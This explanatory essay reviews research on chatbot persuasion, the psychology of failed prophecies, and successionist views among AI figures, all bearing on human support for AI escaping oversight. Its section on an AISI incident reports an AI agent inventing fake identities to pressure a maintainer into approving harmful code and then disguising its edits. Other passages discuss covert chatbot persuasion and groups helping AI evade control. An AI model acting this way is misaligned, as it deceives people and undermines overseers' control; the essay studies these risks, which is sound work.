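Lopez's cases cannot show how much the chatbots influenced users, because nobody knows what those users would have done without them. Controlled experiments can measure this, at least for other causes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Participants talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes. In most cases, the chatbot had instructions to get them to sign a petition, on a subject such as nuclear weapons or the treatment of pigs, without revealing this aim. A control group discussed something neutral, such as recycling. The petitions were real, and people who signed had to enter their name and email address.

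The persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave about 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

The researchers then tested whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. They found no significant correlation across 15 combinations of chatbot and instructions in the first experiment (r = 0.05) or across eight strategies in the second (r = 0.18). With so few comparisons, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. It raised signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the chatbot mix all the methods.

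The chatbots mainly changed the opinions of participants who had not supported the petition, and mainly won signatures from those who already did. If the same is true when the cause is AI, a persuasive chatbot would most affect the behaviour of people who are already sympathetic, such as the nurse who privately pities the hospital's agent and might be persuaded to sign something. However, signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, and the experiments did not test whether a chatbot could get an engineer to deceive his manager.

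### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people who are good at persuasion. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The top-ranked human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

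| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. Forty-three of them came back for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. After this coaching, they still lost to the AI by 4.1 points.

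The AI seems to have won by writing more. It answered almost at once with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing which partners had made false claims.

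In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with an AI to raise more. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

When the researchers followed up with participants in the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The conversations were also typed exchanges between strangers, so the results do not show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a friend. The canvassers had no personal connection to participants like the one Tom had with Nadia, for whom he cooked supper.

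### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in these experiments were paid to have a conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot could influence people's views in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for another eight weeks. The first group used an ordinary chatbot. The second used a chatbot that argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then, at the end, had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

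Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The one overt conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the policy, the covert chatbot would have shifted the vote by about one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the overt conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

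The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features to steer people towards economic topics. Its users were slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

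### Why all of these results can be true

A chatbot can be very persuasive in a conversation even if people seldom have that conversation. The petition trials and the contest with experts ensured that the conversation took place, while the field experiment left it to chance.

That is only part of the explanation, because the covert messages also had little effect on the people who received them. Velez and colleagues estimate that users who had at least one such conversation moved by 0.068 standard deviations, far below 0.36. The covert messages were brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. If the number of claims matters as much as the contest with experts suggests, such short messages should have very little effect.

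The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect as soon as it ended, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. The covert effect was larger, at 0.099, among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours. The comparison is rough because who was in this group depended on what people chose to talk about, but it suggests that fading also explains some, though not all, of the gap between the overt and covert effects.

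The petition results are also consistent with this, since they measured whether people signed. A chatbot could collect many signatures from people who already support a cause without changing public opinion.

Conversations with spiral personas are more like the overt conversation than the covert one. A chatbot covertly promoting AI freedom would seldom get the chance while helping Nadia plan her dinners. If she asks it every evening how it feels about being an AI, it can give its opinion openly each time. The field experiment is therefore reassuring mainly about companies that covertly try to influence ordinary users, and much less so about people who already want to talk to a chatbot about itself. It is unknown whether the effects of such conversations would build up over months or fade after each one.

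### Persuasion about AI itself

None of these trials tested whether AI could persuade people to support less oversight of AI, and no other published trial seems to have done so. One of the petitions opposed facial recognition, so it called for more limits on a technology. Some AI developers have taken an interest in basic income, but supporting that policy is unrelated to who controls their systems.

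The closest test was a smaller experiment that Velez and colleagues ran during the first four weeks. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view to some and a balanced view to others. The favourable version improved opinions of social media by 0.168 standard deviations, and by 0.101 three weeks later. This shows that a chatbot can improve people's opinions of a technology, but the experiment did not involve a technology asking to be free of its owners. The robots that begged people not to switch them off were closer in that respect, though they offered no real argument.

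AI persuasion could have a larger or smaller effect on views about oversight than on the views tested in existing trials. Many people have probably never thought about who should be able to shut down an AI system, and weakly held views may be easier to change. But people might be suspicious of a chatbot that argues for its own freedom, because it has an obvious interest in the answer. Hackenburg and colleagues name the people who audit AI systems as possible targets of persuasion. They did not test this, and an auditor who expects a system to argue for itself may be harder to persuade than a paid survey participant.

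### The agent and the software maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent put pressure on a real person without being told to. *Incident Report* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which agents had to solve a computer security challenge. One agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

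AISI found 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of its 122 test runs. It found no evidence of real harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI is not yet sure when the agent understood it was dealing with the real world.

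Experts disagree about how seriously to take this. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that talk of AI going rogue hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, takes it extremely seriously because agents from several companies have now chosen methods that their operators had not authorised. Both have a point, since people created the conditions for the incident but nobody suggested the false identities.

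The agent was trying to finish a task, and there is no sign that it wanted to be free. If the maintainer had given in, he would have been a victim of deception rather than an ally of AI. The incident is relevant because the agent worked out whose approval it needed and tried to get it. An agent might not need to pretend to be someone else when dealing with a person who already wished AI systems well, though no one has reported such a case.

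### A warning that halves the effect

The maintainer was suspicious of the code, no matter how many people seemed to vouch for it. A short warning can make other people more careful too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot about housing or another political subject, some participants read that such systems can sound confident without being accurate, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The chatbot then argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant had no clear view.

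The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48.1%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The reduction was roughly two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. Trust in AI did not fall significantly, so a company could show such a warning without putting people off its product.

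Orchinik and Rand warned people just before a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and they did not test how long the protection lasts. The warning might work less well on Nadia after a year of evening talks with her chatbot. She could accept that people instruct some chatbots to manipulate their users and still be sure that no one had instructed hers to. If hers were a spiral persona that no one had instructed to recruit her, she would be right, and the warning would have given her no reason to doubt what it said.

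## Why commitment survives, or does not, when predictions fail

A movement that predicts an event by a set date can be publicly proven wrong. For nearly seventy years, the best-known account of how believers respond was *When Prophecy Fails*, a book about a flying saucer group. It reported that committed members grew more certain and recruited harder after the prediction failed. Research published in 2025, based on one co-author's personal papers, has discredited much of that account. Other studies suggest that few groups recruit harder after a failed prediction and that many disband. Those that last tend to have a broader faith to rely on and members who support one another.

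### Dorothy Martin's flood

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials guided her hand to write messages. In 1954 she predicted from these messages that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Her chief supporters were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

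*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that the group made little effort to recruit before the predicted flood and avoided reporters. On the night of 20 December, members waited for a saucer until almost dawn. Martin then said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Within hours, members were telephoning newspapers, and on Christmas Eve they sang carols outside the house in case the aliens still came.

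Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their conduct. Laughead had lost his job for promoting the prophecy, and then the flood did not come. He could give up the belief, which would make his sacrifice pointless, or find a reason why there had been no flood. Each new convert would then make that reason seem more likely to be true. Someone who fears AI but builds it for a living has a similar conflict.

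The psychologists expected this only of believers for whom five conditions held. *When the Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) sets them out. Suppose Nadia's household expects a machine to be running the country by 1 March 2030.

1. The believer holds the belief deeply and it affects what she does. Nadia plans her life around the date.
2. She has taken a step for it that is hard to undo. She has resigned from her job and given the household her savings.
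3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it. Either a machine is running the country on 1 March or it isn't.
4. The refuting event occurs and she recognises it. On 2 March the same ministers are in office, and Nadia knows it.
5. Other believers support her. Tom and the others are at breakfast as usual.

The first two conditions make the belief hard for Nadia to drop, the next two put pressure on her to drop it, and the fifth helps her resist that pressure. If all five held, the psychologists would expect her to be more convinced in March than in February, and to spend the month looking for converts.

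### What Kelly found in the archive

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared *When Prophecy Fails* with Festinger's own papers, including a newly unsealed box, and with UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. In the spring of 1954, Martin's aliens had told her to "spread the news". Laughead wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers in August. According to the book, none of them printed his letter, but the magazine *Roundhouse* published it in September, with a promise of a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. Martin quarrelled with the police over her work with high school students. According to the psychologists' notes, Laughead told five teenage boys that only 144,000 people would be saved, a number he called "pretty select".

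The book also interprets similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, a man came to sell Martin a cemetery plot, and she and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The book includes this in its account of a quiet period. On 18 December, she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as an example of her new zeal.

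The observers took part in the events they were studying. Martin regarded Riecken as a spiritual figure, "Brother Henry", and he encouraged this. On the night of the failure, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help, and Laughead replied with a speech that became famous as an example of dissonance, saying "I've given up just about everything" and "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message about the light that had saved the world.

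Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a dream in which a shining man rescued her from a flood. Martin took the arrival of such people as independent confirmation. Williams also pretended to receive alien messages. When a psychologist came to check on the welfare of the Laugheads' children, Williams revealed that she was a researcher and told her to stop the investigation until she had spoken to her boss. An administrator then told the psychologist to drop the investigation.

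The enthusiasm for publicity lasted a few days. An observer who arrived on Christmas Day found no leadership and no sign of recruitment, and the group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later taught new students as Sister Thedra. They compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, in which she never defends or even describes the prediction.

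On this evidence, it is false that the group hardly recruited before December, and also false that the observers tried to influence it as little as possible. The claim that Martin and the Laugheads kept a "firm, unshaken and lasting" faith is wrong about their faith in the prophecy itself. The burst of publicity did happen, but it was short and an observer helped cause it.

### Whether Kelly overstates his case

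Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that the misrepresentation was deliberate. The notes do show that the psychologists knew about the earlier recruiting and left much of it out of the book. It is harder to tell whether they knew their theory was wrong about this group or had persuaded themselves that it was right.

In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas accepts that the study had ethical problems but thinks Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment. He says Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their belief in UFOs after the prophecy failed. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) had already criticized scholars for judging Festinger's theory only by whether believers tried to win converts. Psychologists have also tested dissonance in many laboratory experiments, so the general idea does not depend on what happened in Martin's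 group.

Kelly replies that Festinger himself set the standard. Festinger held that a messiah's failure refuted his followers' belief in him, not their Judaism, so belief in aliens in general should not count as belief in Martin's flood. This is a fair criticism of the book. But Gulyas's point also matters for anyone worried about people helping AI. Martin and the Laugheads gave up a date and went on to study alien messages together in Latin America. Someone who gave up a forecast about AI but stayed loyal to the AI would still be siding with it.

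The Laugheads' words are also less of a retreat than they may seem. Charles told the same magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds more like a new explanation than an admission of error. The failed prophecy may not have been the only reason the group broke up. Martin left the Chicago area under threat of confinement in a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting to keep their children. The book attributes the group's end to these troubles. Kelly thinks belief had died anyway, but the group was so small and under so many outside pressures that this one case can't show which explanation is right.

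### Two attempts to repeat the finding

Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published the first attempted replication in 1962. They studied a Pentecostal church whose prophet, "Mrs Shepard", seemed to have foretold a nuclear attack. About 135 members went into fallout shelters on 4 July, and 103 of them stayed underground for 42 days. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) reports that when they came out, Mrs Shepard asked, "Did you have victory?" and they all answered, "Yes, praise the Lord!" They reread the prophecies, decided that none had promised an imminent attack, and concluded that God had been testing their faith. They had plenty of chances to recruit, with reporters watching, but did not try.

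Kelly lists this study as one in which failure led to neither lasting conviction nor recruitment. That seems right about recruitment but not about conviction, since both Melton and Balch et al. report that the members' beliefs held firm. The study therefore counts against the prediction about recruitment but gives some support to the prediction about belief.

Balch and colleagues carried out a closer test in Montana. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor who led a small breakaway Baha'i sect, predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5.55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. Roughly 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. They had spent heavily on building shelters, some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near Jensen, and few had close ties with nonbelievers. Three sociologists observed the sect, which met all five of Festinger's conditions.

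In the main shelter, 5.55 passed almost in silence. A large group went out to a restaurant at about half past eight, and nobody mentioned the bombs. Jensen moved the date to 7 May and then to 22 or 23 May, which he later called "grasping at straws". On 16 May he brought a box of his books to a meeting and urged his followers to give them out all over town, but no one took any. About 80 people had attended the feast on the eve of the predicted war, although some were only friends and relatives. Thirty-six came on 16 May, and 11 in late September.

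Most of the people who stayed away still believed in Jensen. After six months, Balch and colleagues could find only four defectors in Missoula, where he lived. But everyone in the Arkansas branch had left, and so had most believers in Colorado and Wyoming. Those who remained talked less about bombs and more about living by the older Baha'i teachings. By 1982 some were recruiting again, mainly newcomers who had not lived through the failure. Jensen went on to set about twenty dates by 1995.

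Hardyck and Braden suggested two reasons why the church they studied did not recruit. Outsiders had not mocked it much, so members felt little need to justify themselves, and members supported one another so well that they did not need converts to reassure them. Balch and colleagues think both reasons also apply to Jensen's sect. They add that it matters whether believers face the failure together and hear an explanation quickly, and they use this to explain why Jensen's followers were so demoralised. An intercom linked Mrs Shepard's shelters, but Jensen had scattered his people over four states with no plan for keeping in touch, and he did not address them as a group for 17 days.

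This explanation is plausible, but part of the evidence for it has weakened. Balch and colleagues cited Martin's group as another case in which a quick explanation kept morale up, relying on *When Prophecy Fails* for the facts. If her group collapsed within weeks, a quick explanation may only delay a group's collapse.

### How many groups survive

The sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed such studies in 1999 and concluded that many groups survive failed predictions. He warned against relying on Martin's group, because so many of its members were covert researchers, and thought Festinger had overemphasized recruitment. Besides recruiting, groups might explain the failure away or come together to reaffirm their faith. They coped better when leaders acted decisively and members supported one another.

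In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) argues that this is wrong and that the group most often breaks up. He attributes the mistake to survivorship bias. Suppose ten groups predict that the world will end in the same year. Eight break up within a month of the failure and two carry on. A scholar who looks for them twenty years later will find only the two that survived, and may conclude that failed prophecies do groups little harm.

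Kelly also rechecked the cases behind the optimistic view that groups survive failed predictions, and reports that of the five groups Melton used, two broke up at once, a third lost many members, and nobody can verify the fate of a fourth. Dawson had listed a Canadian group as a survivor even though, according to the source for the case, it no longer existed.

These corrections make survival look much rarer, but they do not show that the failed predictions caused the groups to break up. Small groups of this kind often break up early anyway. Kelly quotes a historian of UFO belief who found that some local saucer clubs lasted only a few months. To measure the effect of a failed prophecy, someone would have to compare groups that had one with similar groups that did not, and the case studies include no such comparison.

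### How the Adventists outlived their date

The best-known believers to stay committed after a failed prediction came from the movement led by William Miller, an American who calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in 1843 and later revised the date to 1844. Melton puts his following at about 50,000. On 22 October 1844, a group of his followers waited in Hiram Edson's barn in Port Gibson, New York, until midnight passed. Some went home at dawn. Edson led the others in prayer, and they set out to comfort their fellow believers.

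On the way, Edson decided that Miller had the right date but had misunderstood what would happen. Miller had expected Christ to leave a temple in heaven that day and come to Earth. Edson concluded that Christ had instead entered the temple's innermost room to begin a new task. Those who agreed with him became the Seventh-day Adventists, who had several million members by the 1980s. Miller admitted his mistake, and others worked out new dates such as 1854.

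Melton calls Edson's move spiritualisation, in which believers replace a predicted event that anyone could have seen with one that nobody can check. The Universal Link, a network of spiritual groups, did the same after a mysterious figure promised to reveal himself "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas 1967. A year later, a member said that a great release of cosmic energy was under way, which people could feel without understanding it.

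Martin's followers also had an explanation of this kind, so having one does not ensure that a group survives. Other differences could account for the Adventists' survival. Miller had argued from the Bible, which his followers already trusted, so they could admit that he had misread it without doubting the Bible itself, whereas Martin's followers had only her word for what the aliens had said. This fits Kelly's finding that groups with a widely accepted source of authority do better than those that rely on private revelation. Size probably helped too, because among 50,000 disappointed people someone was likely to think of a convincing reinterpretation, and even if most of them left, enough would remain to found a church.

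Martin's followers could also leave without giving up much of what they believed. Many had explored flying saucers and the occult before they met her, and some went back to those circles after the group ended. Members of an online group for AI freedom might similarly drift away to other forums without changing their opinions.

Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, questions the idea of a failed prediction. Jehovah's Witnesses have changed their calculations about the last days several times, but Chryssides argues that they do not share Festinger's idea of prophecy as a forecast that can fail. This view of prophecy may explain why the organisation has lasted. Its members were still disappointed when dates passed, and two studies that Kelly cites found that recruiting suffered.

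### Sacrifice, friends and strict rules

*When Prophecy Fails* emphasizes that the people who gave up the most for the prophecy were then the most faithful. A writer for *Discover* doubted this even before the archive opened, because the group broke up within weeks and there was little sign that most of its members believed for more than a few days. It is also unclear whether Laughead stayed loyal because he had lost his job or lost his job because he was already the most loyal.

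The evidence that friendships sustain commitment is stronger. Jensen's followers in Missoula saw one another all the time and stayed, while those in Arkansas, who had few fellow believers nearby, all left. The Missoula group also lived near Jensen, so friendship may not be the only reason they stayed. But the pattern matches the research on recruitment, in which bonds with members mattered more than doctrine. A member who has lost touch with everyone outside the group has to give up all her friends when she gives up the belief.

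The economist Laurence Iannaccone gave another explanation of commitment in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994). Churches that forbid drinking, demand odd clothes or discourage outside friendships often have very devoted members. Iannaccone argues that such rules keep out free riders, people who enjoy what a group offers but contribute little. Singing in a full and enthusiastic congregation is a pleasure, for example, but half-hearted members spoil it. The rules also leave those who remain with fewer things to do outside the church.

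For example, suppose a group that campaigns for AI freedom has 20 members. Ten give it ten hours a week and ten give it one hour, so the average is 5.5. Each member gets one point of benefit for every hour of that average, because an active group is better company, so everyone gets 5.5 points. The group then tells its members to wear its badge at work. The committed members lose 2 points each by wearing it, since their colleagues already know their views. The half-hearted members would lose 12 points each, more than they would gain from belonging even if everybody gave ten hours, so they leave. The average rises to ten, and each remaining member now gets 10 − 2 = 8 points.

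The group has halved, and its total effort has fallen from 110 hours a week to 100, but its members have more reason to stay. A harsher rule would backfire. If the badge had taken 6 points from each committed member, each would have been left with 4, fewer than at the start. Iannaccone likewise thought that a church could be too strict.

The theory explains devotion in ordinary times better than it explains loyalty after a failed prediction. Jensen's followers had given up a lot to belong, and most of them still stopped turning up. In the example, if five of the ten remaining members lose heart and do nothing, the average falls to five hours and everyone's benefit drops from 8 points to 3. That may tempt others to give up too, so a strict group could collapse quickly.

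Most online groups that sympathise with AI are not strict at all. Joining a forum requires no sacrifice, so forums can attract many people who will do very little. A group that secretly helped AI systems escape oversight would be strict even if it did not intend to be, because its members would risk their jobs and perhaps prison. Iannaccone's reasoning suggests that such a group would be small and unusually committed.

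### If the predicted AI does not arrive

The studies of failed prophecy all concern religious or UFO groups, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. The closest AI parallel is a predicted date that passes without the promised machine arriving. Nadia's household made a testable claim, and by 2 March 2030 it has proved false. A belief that AI will surpass humanity one day is much harder to refute because it has no deadline. The belief that AI ought to be free is not a prediction, so no missed date could disprove it.

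Going by the evidence, the household is unlikely to start a recruiting drive. If its members are together and Tom has an explanation ready, they may stay cheerful for a while. They might say that the machine is already in charge and working through the ministers, which would be as hard to check as Edson's temple. Newer members and those who live elsewhere would probably leave first. If the household broke up, some members would still want AI to be free.

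The source of the date should matter too. If a chatbot revealed it to Nadia in private, the household is in about the same position as Martin's followers. If it came from published forecasts of computing power, members can say that the forecasters identified the right trend but misjudged its timing. Unlike the Millerites, they might point to machines that had improved in the meantime. That would make it reasonable to keep some of the belief, and also easier to excuse the part that failed.

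People who hoped for a reward have less reason to stay, because they can see that each postponement makes the reward more distant.

### If a company retires a cherished model

Most people who love a chatbot have made no prediction that its retirement could disprove. Its retirement is a loss to them, so research on bereavement may be a better guide to their reactions than research on prophecy. A few might have believed that the company would never dare to retire the model, or that the model would find a way to prevent it. Those beliefs would fail on the day the company retired the model.

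The belief that a companion lives on is harder to refute. When the English prophet Joanna Southcott died in 1814 without bearing the holy child she had promised, a follower explained that the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven. Melton says most of her followers stayed. Nadia could decide that her companion is still present inside the next model and that the right words would wake it. No reply from the new model would prove her wrong, particularly if its replies tended to agree with her.

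A retired model differs from a lost messiah because the company can bring it back. OpenAI had already restored GPT-4o once, so users who had seen this had a sensible reason to keep asking. This hope can keep a campaign going for months without any cognitive dissonance. It should fade as success becomes less likely, except among people who have made friends in the campaign and would miss them. The retirement could also make people more hostile to oversight, because anyone who already thought the company was cruel would see it as proof.

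### If a favoured AI does serious harm

If the hospital's scheduling agent postpones an urgent operation and the patient dies, the death clearly refutes the belief that this agent is harmless. But someone can still believe that AI systems do less harm than people, because one death is weak evidence for or against that comparison. The death also doesn't contradict the predictions of a successionist who accepts that many people may die on the way to a better world.

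Sympathisers could excuse the mistake in many ways, such as by blaming an older version of the software or the restrictions staff had placed on the agent. People who distrust the hospital might suspect its managers of shifting the blame. Some might blame the patient. A popular saying in People Unlimited, a group devoted to living forever, was that "every death is a suicide", according to Inverse. Even so, after members died, the group moved from bold claims of immortality to softer ones about stopping or reversing ageing.

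None of the failed prophecies described here is a good guide to how a death would affect commitment. When the bombs Jensen had predicted did not fall, his followers were embarrassed and in debt, but nobody had been hurt. A death brings grieving relatives, an inquiry and perhaps a trial, which make it harder to explain away. Casual supporters would probably leave quickly. Those who stayed might face ridicule or anger. Hardyck and Braden thought this would make believers argue their case harder, but no later study has confirmed it.

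The engineer who secretly left the limit off is in the worst position. He cannot undo what he did, and if he admits that the agent was dangerous, he admits to helping cause a death. Dissonance theory predicts that he will look hard for another explanation for the death. Or he may know that he was wrong and keep quiet because he is afraid of prison. His manager would struggle to tell which is true, and in either case she still would not know that the limit was off.

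## How pro-autonomy views spread among people who build AI

Most people who build AI do not seem to want it to escape human control. A few have said they would not mind, and some of those train models, run companies or decide which projects get funding. Reporters have met them at invitation-only gatherings in San Francisco and New York, but no published survey appears to show how many people hold this view. One plausible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the view lets people who fear AI but build it anyway think well of themselves.

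### What a few people can do

A thousand forum members who want AI systems to be free can sign petitions, but they lack the access of a single manager at a large AI company, who can cut the time her team spends testing a new model from eight weeks to two. An investor can also have influence by paying for a project that nobody else would fund, a famous scientist by making an odd opinion respectable, and a head of research by choosing colleagues who share it.

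Jasmine Sun, a journalist who studies the culture of Silicon Valley, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that very few people know how to build the most advanced AI, so their beliefs can determine how it develops. Companies have offered some of them pay packages of around $100 million. She gives the example of DeepMind, which almost ran out of money early on because it had no product or business plan. The investor Luke Nosek rescued it because he believed that machines could match human intelligence, though other investors thought he was crazy.

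Personal beliefs can also tighten control over AI. Sun says that Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies, against its commercial interest, because of its leaders' principles. She also suspects that some executives pretend to care about safety to attract researchers who do. A model that ignores customers' wishes is hard to sell, so even an owner who wanted AI to be free would have a financial reason to keep it obedient.

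### How a view passes through a circle of friends

An elite affinity network is a group of influential people who are connected by friendship, work, money or a shared outlook, and who pass ideas and favours to one another. Nobody seems to have traced how successionism spreads from person to person through such a network, so this example is invented. Victor, a rich investor, thinks AI should inherit the world. Ruth works at an AI company with 2,000 staff. She and 39 of her colleagues half agree with him, but she has never told anyone.

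1. Victor selects like minds. He holds a dinner for people at the company whose posts or talks suggest that they might be interested. Thirty of the 40 sympathisers come, including Ruth, along with 20 colleagues who are merely curious.
2. The guests speak privately. Victor asks them not to repeat who said what, and Ruth discovers that most of the room agrees with her. At the company she is still in a minority of 2%, but it no longer feels that way.
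3. The guests admire boldness. One says that people and AI might share the planet, and gets polite nods. Another says that human extinction would be fine, and everyone remembers him. At the next dinner, several people go further than they did at the first.
4. They do one another favours. Victor invests in a guest's new company, the guest hires Ruth to run its research, and Ruth hires two people she met at dinner.

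The people in this story are helping people they like and trust, much as the converts in the research on recruitment joined movements through friends, so nobody has to plot anything. The dinners may matter even if they change few minds, because people who already held the view end up with more influence. The same steps could spread almost any opinion, including that AI is too dangerous to build.

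Vox reported that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investment programme Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in the computing company of Guillaume Verdon, who founded the e/acc movement. But Tan invests in start-ups for a living, and he may simply have expected to make money.

### Who gets admired in Silicon Valley

Sun goes to the AI industry's parties and conferences and interviews its researchers off the record, work she calls an "anthropology of disruption". She has found that the lowest-status label among Silicon Valley's investors and start-up founders is "doomer", someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. They believe technology has produced nearly all human progress, so they see a doomer as someone who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution.

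Sun also describes "vice signalling", in which founders win admiration by sounding irresponsible. One start-up, Mechanize, advertises that it will automate all human labour. Another, Cluely, told its customers to "cheat on everything". She worries that impressionable young people will learn to see caution as embarrassing and avoid careers in safety.

Many staff at AI companies themselves fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and technical safety work is well respected there, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about the risks. So the pressure to sound bold seems to be stronger among the people who fund AI than among those who train it. People who mock caution also don't necessarily want AI to be free of human control. A founder who promises to replace every worker, for example, is selling employers AI that will follow their orders.

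Qureshi, who interviewed Sun in June 2026, wondered whether the most shocking remarks were just edgy humour. Sun agreed that many are exaggerated, but thinks even jokes can affect what people do. People in Silicon Valley joke about a "permanent underclass" who will own no part of the AI industry when AI takes all the jobs. Few take this literally, yet several young workers told Sun that fear of it led them to seek jobs at AI companies. Her example concerns money, and it is unclear whether jokes about succession have a similar effect.

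### The "Worthy Successor" meetings

Daniel Faggella, who argues that AI could deserve to replace us, has organised invitation-only meetings on the subject. Tangermann's *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*, citing a *WIRED* report, describes the one in San Francisco as a lavish party about the "posthuman transition". Faggella, who had a reason to make his own party's guests sound impressive, said they included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion and most of the important philosophers of advanced AI.

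The New York meeting took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape the American government's AI policy, and it applauded Faggella loudly. To attend, Vox's reporter had to agree to name only the main speakers.

A biologist wanted people to merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution and ours, and he accepted that only some people would survive. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be all right if no humans survived, because something of the human spirit would live on in AI, which had learned from human writing.

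Not everyone at the meeting supported successionism. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should remain a tool, and the reporter who attended thinks successionism should be resisted. There is also no sign that the AI companies sent staff to represent them. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. If so, the meeting is better evidence that their view is rare than that it is common. Victor's dinner similarly shows how 2% of a company can form a majority in a room.

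The researcher on the balcony is stronger evidence because he stated his own view. He shows that at least one person at a leading AI company accepts human extinction and will say so to a stranger on condition of anonymity. Vox concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view". It may have influential supporters, but one meeting can't show that it has many.

### The "cheerful apocalyptics"

David A. Price wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that he used to divide AI's leaders into two camps. Optimists thought it would be easy to make AI serve human interests, and doomers wanted to stop building it before it killed everyone. He then noticed a third camp, who asked what would be so bad about being replaced, and he called them the "cheerful apocalyptics".

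The headline of Landymore's article, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, overstates what those figures said. Richard Sutton said openly that human extinction might be acceptable, which is very different from hoping for it. As Landymore acknowledges, Sutton doesn't run a large technology company or design its models. Faggella is a market researcher, and the best-known evidence of Larry Page's views is an argument at a birthday party in 2015. All three have some influence, but none is known to be training the most powerful systems today.

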